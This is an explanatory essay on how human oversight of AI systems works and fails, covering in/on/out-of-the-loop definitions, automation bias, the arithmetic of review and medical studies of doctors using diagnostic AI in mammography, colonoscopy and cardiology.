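# How human oversight of AI systems fails, and the ethics of keeping people in, on or out of the loop

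## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human oversight of AI means giving a person some power over what an automated system does, whether to approve its decisions, to watch it and step in, or to review its work afterwards. Hospitals, courts, armies and welfare offices all use systems that make or prepare decisions about people, and each has to choose how much of a decision to leave to the machine. Legislators have made part of that choice for them, as in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

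Engineers have studied human oversight of machines for decades under the name "supervisory control", in which an operator mostly watches a machine run and sometimes corrects it. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gave two reasons for keeping a person in the loop. First, a person can catch mistakes. If a credit-scoring program turns down an adult because it has the wrong age on file, a clerk who sees the applicant's photograph may notice. Second, a person can be held responsible for harm, which gives them a motive to prevent it. An organisation can get the second benefit without the first by appointing someone to take the blame for errors they could not have stopped. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

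### Three setups

Suppose a navigation app shows a driver a route across town and waits for the driver to accept it. The driver is *in the loop*, because a person must act on each decision before it takes effect. Now suppose the app changes the route by itself when traffic builds up, shows a notice, and carries on unless the driver cancels. The driver is then *on the loop*, watching a system that acts by itself and able to intervene. Finally, suppose a delivery firm's driverless van computes its own route and follows it. A manager may read the log later, but the van's routing is *fully automated*, or "out of the loop", because no person checks the decision before it takes effect.

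The *overseer* is the person who approves, watches or reviews the system's decisions. The *decision subject* is the person a decision affects. This is usually someone other than the overseer, such as a patient, defendant or benefit claimant, although a person using a navigation app is both. An overseer *overrides* the system by rejecting or replacing its proposed decision.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in" from "on" the loop by the person's causal role. A person in the loop is a gate, because the system produces no output until the person allows it. A person on the loop is a switch, who can divert a process that otherwise runs by default. The two arrangements can be very similar. On an older scale of automation, a level-five computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a level-six computer gives the human a limited time to veto. The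 scale treats this as one more step, but Baum and Laux hold that the person's role changes in kind. The difference matters if the overseer falls asleep, because the level-five system stops and the level-six system keeps running.

The same person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation for each lane change, picks its own detours unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on the decision in question.

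### One phrase, several meanings

Researchers and regulators do not use these terms consistently. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to people who help to train a system. Rahwan includes workers who label images and anyone who marks an email as spam, although none of them approves decisions about people. A European Commission expert group proposed different definitions in 2019, which the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats. There, "in the loop" means the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle, so a cancel button would be enough. "On the loop" also covers intervention during the system's design.

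The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) illustrates the confusion. It defines "in the loop" much as above, as a setup in which no decision goes ahead without a person's affirmative act. Its example of "over the loop", another name for "on the loop", is a GPS system that offers several routes for the driver to pick. But picking a route is surely an affirmative act, so the example also fits "in the loop". The PDPC seems to have in mind the driver's freedom to change the settings during the trip.

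After-the-fact review is also hard to classify. Baum and Laux count a weekly audit of logs as a delayed form of being on the loop, since the auditor can still correct the system's future behaviour. That makes sense from an engineer's point of view, but correcting future behaviour does not help a person whose case has already been decided. This is a good reason to keep calling such a system fully automated.

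Even when people agree on what these terms mean, the terms may describe only a system's formal setup. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives examples in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the program. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements and recommends that organisations treat them as automated from the start. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied to anyone.

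The Ofqual example is the stronger of the two. Officers who often agree with a score may be rubber-stamping it, or the score may often be right. To tell which, one has to look at what officers did when the program was wrong.

### The person as an oracle

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to define the person's role precisely enough to reveal when it is only a token one. They borrowed the idea of an *oracle machine* from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can, at certain points, output a question and immediately receive an answer from a source outside the program. In the human version, a developer writes the program and the overseer supplies the answers, which the developer can neither predict nor control. Despite the name, the oracle isn't necessarily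 wise, and the overseer may be exhausted or answering at random.

Many questions that a program puts to a person make no difference, so Chiodo and colleagues define a *real query* as one that does. If all the program's possible runs are drawn as a branching tree, a question is a real query when the tree forks at that question and the branches lead to different sets of possible results.

In a small example from arithmetic, a program tries to guess a whole number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even, and the answer rules out no value of *n*. It then asks whether *k* is even. The two answers together determine whether *n* is odd or even, which rules out half of all whole numbers. Only the second question is a real query, but it too would have ruled out nothing without the first. Whether an overseer's answer counts therefore depends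 on the whole program, and the overseer cannot tell from the screen that shows the question.

Counting real queries gives three types of setup, and the navigation app can take the form of any of them.

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, the app presents one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the very end. The app presents the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and one that passes filling stations regularly, and the driver's choice is the result.
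- In *involved interaction* there is more than one, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. The driver types that they want to visit their sibling. The app asks when, then what they need to bring, then who else is coming, and each answer shapes the next question. The result may be a route, or a suggestion to take the train, or to go on another day, closer to the sibling's birthday.

In mathematical terms, the three correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction. A long questionnaire does not guarantee involvement. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are mathematically nearly equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. No driver could use that list. Chiodo and colleagues note that people do not operate like abstract oracles, and a designer has to consider both the computation and the person.

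Researchers disagree about whether a driver who must accept or reject a proposed route is in the loop. Baum and Laux say the driver is, as most people would, because the driver's approval is mandatory, however routine. Chiodo and colleagues class the same driver as a trivial monitor, the first type on the list, because the driver can stop the app but has no influence on which route it computes. Baum and Laux ask whether anything can happen without the person, while Chiodo and colleagues ask how much of the result comes from the person, which may be nothing even when the person's approval is required.

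The word "trivial" depends on the convention that stopping a process is not a result, though. Chiodo and colleagues adopt this convention while letting the overseer press an emergency stop at any query. This is harmless for a driver, who can reject one route and find another. But when the proposal is to cut off somebody's benefit, a refusal to sign is a result, and it is the one the claimant cares about. Chiodo and colleagues grant that stopping a process is a crucial safety role, even though it is trivial as a contribution to the computation.

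Chiodo and colleagues recommend more than trivial monitoring where possible, and involved interaction above all. Their argument is partly mathematical. With a given oracle, a program that can consult it repeatedly can solve more problems than one that can consult it only once. The practical argument is that each question exposes an intermediate step in terms a person can follow. This splits one large black box into a series of smaller ones and gives the overseer several chances to notice a problem before it affects anyone. The case is nearly all theoretical, and it does not establish that real overseers make fewer mistakes this way. Chiodo and colleagues concede that long exchanges tire people and let biases accumulate, and that a large number of clicks can hide shallow engagement. Long exchanges also make it harder to trace a bad result to any one choice.

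### Five places to fail and four conditions for success

One member of the team advised more than 25 AI startups between 2020 and 2022, and kept hearing developers say that some problem would be human error and therefore not their responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues responded by sorting failures into five categories, ordered from purely technical to wholly social. The right-hand column below applies each category to the navigation app.

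| Where the failure lies | Examples from Chiodo and colleagues | What it could look like in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Biased or wrong outputs, unexpected inputs | The map lacks a new one-way street |
| Workflow | Too little time or power for the person, late warnings | The notice of a detour appears after the turning |
| Interface | Incomprehensible or incomplete outputs, poor training | The screen shows a blue line and no reason for it |
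| Human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The driver follows the line past a "road closed" sign |
| Outside pressure | Unreasonable laws or expectations, poor safety culture | The employer fines drivers who leave the route |

Only one of the five kinds of failure concerns the person overseeing the system. When two firearms got past an automated scanner at a sports stadium, the official explanation was human error, but Chiodo and colleagues blame the way the organisers had combined the scanner with staff. They find all five kinds of failure in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. They also expect the most likely failures to vary with the setup. A trivial monitor, who has little to do, is most prone to fatigue and fear of stopping the system. Endpoint action depends on a single decision, so a confusing screen at that moment can ruin it. Involved interaction suffers most from unclear roles.

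In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derived four conditions for effective oversight from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk.

The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's objections. The overseer also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough, though not everything, to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it. The third requirement is *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes the ability to pay attention. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense, through no personal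 weakness. Similarly, the EDPS mentions that operators hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Finally, the overseer needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk, and a bonus for fast approvals may well get in the way.

Sterz and colleagues equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens, and the fourth supplies the fitting intentions. The formula can also be used to test whether blame is fair. An organisation that gives its overseer a button that doesn't work, or two seconds per case, disables its safeguard and removes the grounds for holding the overseer responsible. If it blames the overseer anyway, it makes that person a moral crumple zone.

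### Why watching is hard

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite other available evidence. A driver might turn into a closed road because the screen shows it open, or overlook a hazard because the app gave no warning. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard description, in which the machine's output becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People check less because they assume the machine has checked. Experimenters have measured the effect in doctors who read scans. People also make the opposite mistake, overriding correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

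Lapses of vigilance are a separate problem, and they affect even people who do not trust the machine at all. Drawing on laboratory studies from around 1950, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting fake anomalies at intervals and recording how operators respond. Bainbridge had warned against a cruder version, in which designers make the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting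 it. Planted tests probably avoid this problem only if operators soon learn which anomalies were drills.

The *ironies of automation* in Bainbridge's title concern the work that designers leave for people. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Skills fade without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring becomes a beginner again. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Before automation, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a monitor who must act at once has no time to do this. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing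 the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She was writing about process plants and flight decks, but the loss of skill, which researchers call *deskilling*, is now an open question in medicine.

### The arithmetic of review

Human review can make matters worse even when the overseer is alert, skilled and free to act, because a person who can overturn wrong decisions can also overturn right ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The most demanding standard they describe, "synergy", requires the overseer to intervene on wrong outputs and leave the good ones alone.

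Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of those wrong decisions that the overseer overturns and puts right, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the overseer overturns by mistake. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *h*) + *f*(1 − *e*).

The first term covers the errors that the overseer missed and the second the errors that the overseer made. The sum is smaller than *e* only if

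*h·e* > *f*·(1 − *e*).

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. An overseer catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions. The overseer fixes 30 of the 50 errors, leaving 20, and spoils 47 or 48 of the 950 correct decisions. Total errors rise from 50 to about 68, even though the overseer catches most of the mistakes and accepts 95% of the correct decisions. If the overseer wrongly overturned only 1% of the correct decisions, that would add just 9 or 10 errors, and the total would fall to about 30.

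Equivalently, *h/f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *h/f* is how many times as likely the overseer is to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At an error rate of 5%, the ratio must exceed 19. The first overseer above has a ratio of 12 and the second has a ratio of 60. The required ratio rises steeply as the system improves, as the table shows for an overseer who catches 60% of errors.

| System's error rate *e* | Required ratio *h/f* | Highest tolerable *f* when *h* = 60% |
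|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

The bottom rows are even harder in practice, because the table holds *h* at 60%, whereas vigilance research suggests that people miss more errors when errors are rare. An overseer who approves everything has *h* and *f* both at zero, so the organisation pays for oversight that leaves the number of errors unchanged.

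Review easily helps at the top of the table, but the EDPS holds that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into use until it is fixed. Blanket review may therefore be useful only for a fairly narrow range of systems, those good enough to run but not too good for an ordinary overseer to improve.

One way to widen it is to send the overseer only the doubtful cases, where *e* is higher. Sterz and colleagues describe a method where the program produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set has one member, and a person chooses if it has several. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. The method requires a program that can identify its own doubtful cases, and the EDPS cautions that many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own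 competence.

An organisation has to take measurements to know which side of the inequality it is on. The EDPS suggests tracking the error detection rate, which is *h*, and the frequency of overrides. Override frequency is misleading on its own. The first overseer above overrides about 78 decisions in 1,000, which looks diligent, but about 60% of those overrides are mistakes. To separate *h* from *f*, the organisation has to audit a sample of cases, including some that nobody overturned, and work out the right answer for each.

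So far every error has counted the same, which is rarely true. Let *M* be the cost of a wrong decision that stands, and *W* the cost of a correct decision that the overseer overturns. Review lowers the total cost of errors only if

*h·e·M* > *f*·(1 − *e*)·*W*.

With the first overseer and an error rate of 5%, review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a spoiled correct decision. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio must be above about 8. The overseer's wages also count against review. Suppose a navigation system gets one route in a hundred wrong, and an overseer rejects 5% of the good routes, delaying each of those trips by a few minutes. The overseer is well worth having if the bad routes lead the wrong way up a motorway, but does more harm than good if they are only two minutes slow.

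The PDPC advises organisations to choose the level of human involvement mainly by the probability and severity of harm, which are roughly *e* and *M*. It mentions only in a footnote that they should also ask whether a person's involvement is feasible or meaningful, although *h* and *f* affect the outcome just as much. A firm that correctly judges its system to be dangerous and appoints an overseer for that reason can end up doing more harm than before.

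## Doctors who read scans and make diagnoses with AI

Diagnostic AI usually works as an adviser. A program marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, puts a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, or lists likely diagnoses for a set of symptoms. A doctor looks at the same evidence and accepts or rejects the output. The doctor is in the loop because the finding has no effect until the doctor signs the report.

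A doctor may see the AI's output together with the scan, or may have to record a finding before the output appears. The order matters because it affects how errors combine. Suppose a doctor misses 20 cancers in 100, the AI misses 10, and the hospital follows up whenever either of them flags a scan. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 2 cancers in 100. But a doctor who sees the AI's output first, and doesn't search where the AI has flagged nothing, will miss all 10 that the AI missed. Psychologists call the influence of an answer one has already seen "anchoring", and a routine that makes people commit to their own answer first "cognitive forcing". Cognitive forcing takes longer because the doctor has to consider each case twice.

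### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether making a judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation helps when the AI malfunctions. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation, but they had edited the recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction. Half of the participants saw the recommendation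 before they listened. The other half listened and answered, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The group that judged first gave about equally accurate unaided answers throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means that participants went along with it 42% of the time.

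They also did worse than the AI while it still worked. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time and participants who had its help were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants without its help. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight, doing better than the AI alone or doing no worse than the doctor alone. The participants did not meet both standards in any block.

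Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not changed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

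Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who did so ended up 52% accurate, close to chance, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Some of them had the right answer and then changed it. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap is less than two standard errors, which is too small to show that judging first does harm, but judging first clearly doesn't guarantee accuracy. A bare "normal" or "abnormal" from the AI may be part of the trouble, since it gives doctors no reasoning to check and they can only choose between their own answer and the AI's.

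A laboratory task with a sudden collapse to 0% differs greatly from clinical work, where doctors can examine the patient and failures may be subtler. But doctors have also overlooked a failing system in real use. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that researchers who later checked 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily work out how often the alerts are wrong. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers, who can see thousands of cases together, to share the job of detecting malfunctions.

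### Wrong advice, experience and training

Radiologists had shown the same weakness three years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. The last column below uses the published figures to estimate how many of those 40 mammograms each group rated incorrectly.

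| Experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 29% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong, and over the whole set they were barely more accurate than the advice. The other two groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. Sánchez points out, though, that the AI was fake, no patient was at risk, and real systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but doesn't measure how often it misleads them at work.

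Experience may protect doctors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's arteries, and some of the AI's alarms were false. On the falsely flagged scans, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported none in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

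An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. But in screening, a missed cancer is probably more worrying than a false alarm, which leads to another test, because nothing prompts a follow-up until symptoms appear.

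Doctors can be misled by an AI's errors even when they have been trained to evaluate its output critically and are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect performance on the three sound cases, the loss on the faulty ones was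 about twice that. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial did not measure how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could use GPT-4 on difficult written cases scored a median of 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and far stronger models have since overtaken it. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez hypothesizes that some kinds of output are easier to check than others. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. If so, better language models won't by themselves make doctors better at knowing when to believe them.

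### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or the usual method. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was small enough to be chance. Sánchez summarises an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

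In Sweden, two radiologists usually examine every mammogram, a method called double reading. In the trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A 44% cut in reading means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, so roughly one mammogram in nine went to a second radiologist.

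The AI in this workflow gave advice and also determined how much human attention each mammogram got. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and two read the riskiest ones, as they would have without the AI. This resembles the selective review that Sterz and colleagues describe, where overseers concentrate on the doubtful cases, except that here one radiologist still read each easy case.

The trial is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, because it measured the net effect of an AI that was usually right. Suppose an AI marks 85 of 100 cancers. With the AI, a radiologist's detection rate rises from 75% to 85% for the marked cancers and falls from 75% to 40% for the 15 unmarked ones. The radiologist then finds 78 cancers instead of 75, but the women whose cancers the AI missed are worse off than before.

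In data from Norway's screening programme, the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read the scans for the other 13%, with some reason to expect them to be normal. The AI had given its top score to only 45% of the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better with those that surfaced between rounds.

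Other programmes have kept the AI's opinion apart from the radiologists'. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the first readings independent but saves no labour unless the AI replaces someone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers and the AI alone did about as well. The same review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's, because the trials addressed different questions.

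Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian proposal that could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening now detects. Where two people normally read each mammogram, cutting human reading by more than half means that some mammograms get no human reading. The Swedish trial did not test this, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Nobody has yet reported whether AI-supported screening changes the number of deaths from breast cancer, or how many harmless cancers it leads doctors to treat.

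### The stethoscope that surgeries stopped using

An AI device can't cause automation bias in doctors who don't use it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive an AI stethoscope, with training, or to carry on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and three algorithms report whether the patient shows signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease. After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed no more heart failure than the control group. Their rate was 0.94 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02.

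One explanation is that practices rarely used the device. The 96 practices had about 702,000 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with it, so fewer than 2% of patients were examined. By the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Kelshiker, one of the lead researchers, told Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the device added extra steps and did not fit well with practices' record systems.

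The same trial produced more favourable headlines in August 2025, when newspapers reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. That figure came from comparing examined patients with apparently similar patients at the control practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley objects that this comparison is no longer randomised and that, because of missing data, it includes only about half of the examined patients. The trial's published protocol let doctors decide when to use the device. Doctors are more likely to use it on patients they already suspect of having heart trouble, and those patients are more likely to have it, with or without the AI.

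So the stethoscope may work well for doctors who use it, but the trial did not establish this. The doctors who gave it up were not necessarily being stubborn. A blood test or heart scan showed that two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure did not have it. That many false alarms may be acceptable for catching a serious disease early, but a busy doctor has to deal with the referrals and worried patients, and does not see the cases that the device might have caught.

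### Do doctors lose the skill?

Bainbridge expected operators who mostly monitor a machine to lose the ability to do its job. The main medical test of this prediction so far comes from colonoscopy. Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI that flags adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, as the doctor moves the camera. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI was available on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

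This was an observational study, with no random assignment and no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Differences in patients, season or workload between the two periods may have contributed to the decline. If doctors kept the AI for the more worrying cases, they would also have found fewer adenomas in the procedures without it. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for known differences, but unknown ones could still explain it.

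The most substantial reply is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

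Several differences between the two studies might explain their conflicting results. The Norwegian measure left out the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to overlook and among those that AI helps doctors find. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had lost it for good by the last phase. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If doctors are making less effort rather than losing skill, the decline might well disappear once they know the AI isn't coming back. Neither study tested this, and the Norwegian one also lacked a comparison group.

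For beginners, the worry is that they might never acquire the skill in the first place. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, retrospectively compared only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

On present evidence, deskilling is a plausible risk of unknown size, and it has to be weighed against the benefits of AI while it is running. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points, more than the 6 points that the Polish doctors lost without it. A hospital that always has the AI available may therefore benefit overall even if its doctors lose some skill. But the hospital would then depend on the AI never failing unnoticed, and the heart-sound experiment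 gives little reason to expect that doctors would notice a failure. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI, which would at least show how large the risk is.

### Disagreeing with the AI in court

When a doctor wrongly overrides an AI, the record shows that the AI had given the right answer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might judge this, in which Michael Bernstein of Brown and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. For *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the team later gave the same case to 282 other people and varied how often the radiologist had looked at the scan. The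 table combines the results of the two experiments.

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |
| *Second experiment* | |
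| The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag | 75% |
| The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the flag | 53% |

The researchers call the increase from 56% to 73% an "AI penalty". In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 79% of the mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI, according to a November news report, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Fewer sided against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

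The penalty for overriding AI also appears in treatment decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Germany to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. American laypeople rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale. For giving the standard dose, the doctor scored 5.45 when agreeing with the AI and 5.03 when overriding it. For the unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. With either dose, the same treatment was rated 0.42 points less reasonable when the doctor had overridden the AI.

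German physicians, who serve as expert witnesses in courts that rely heavily on them, also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier American experiment with similar results. But the finding is much less reassuring if the aim is for doctors to think for themselves.

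A radiologist who is fairly sure that an AI's flag is a false alarm now has a reason to order another scan anyway, because it avoids the risk of a lawsuit. The patient bears the anxiety, discomfort and expense. When the AI finds nothing, agreeing with it carries no more legal risk than working alone, and perhaps slightly less. In both situations, following the AI is safer for the doctor, whatever the doctor thinks of the scan. A hospital that appoints doctors to check an AI may therefore end up paying them to approve its findings without really checking them. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured whether doctors order more tests because of this legal risk.

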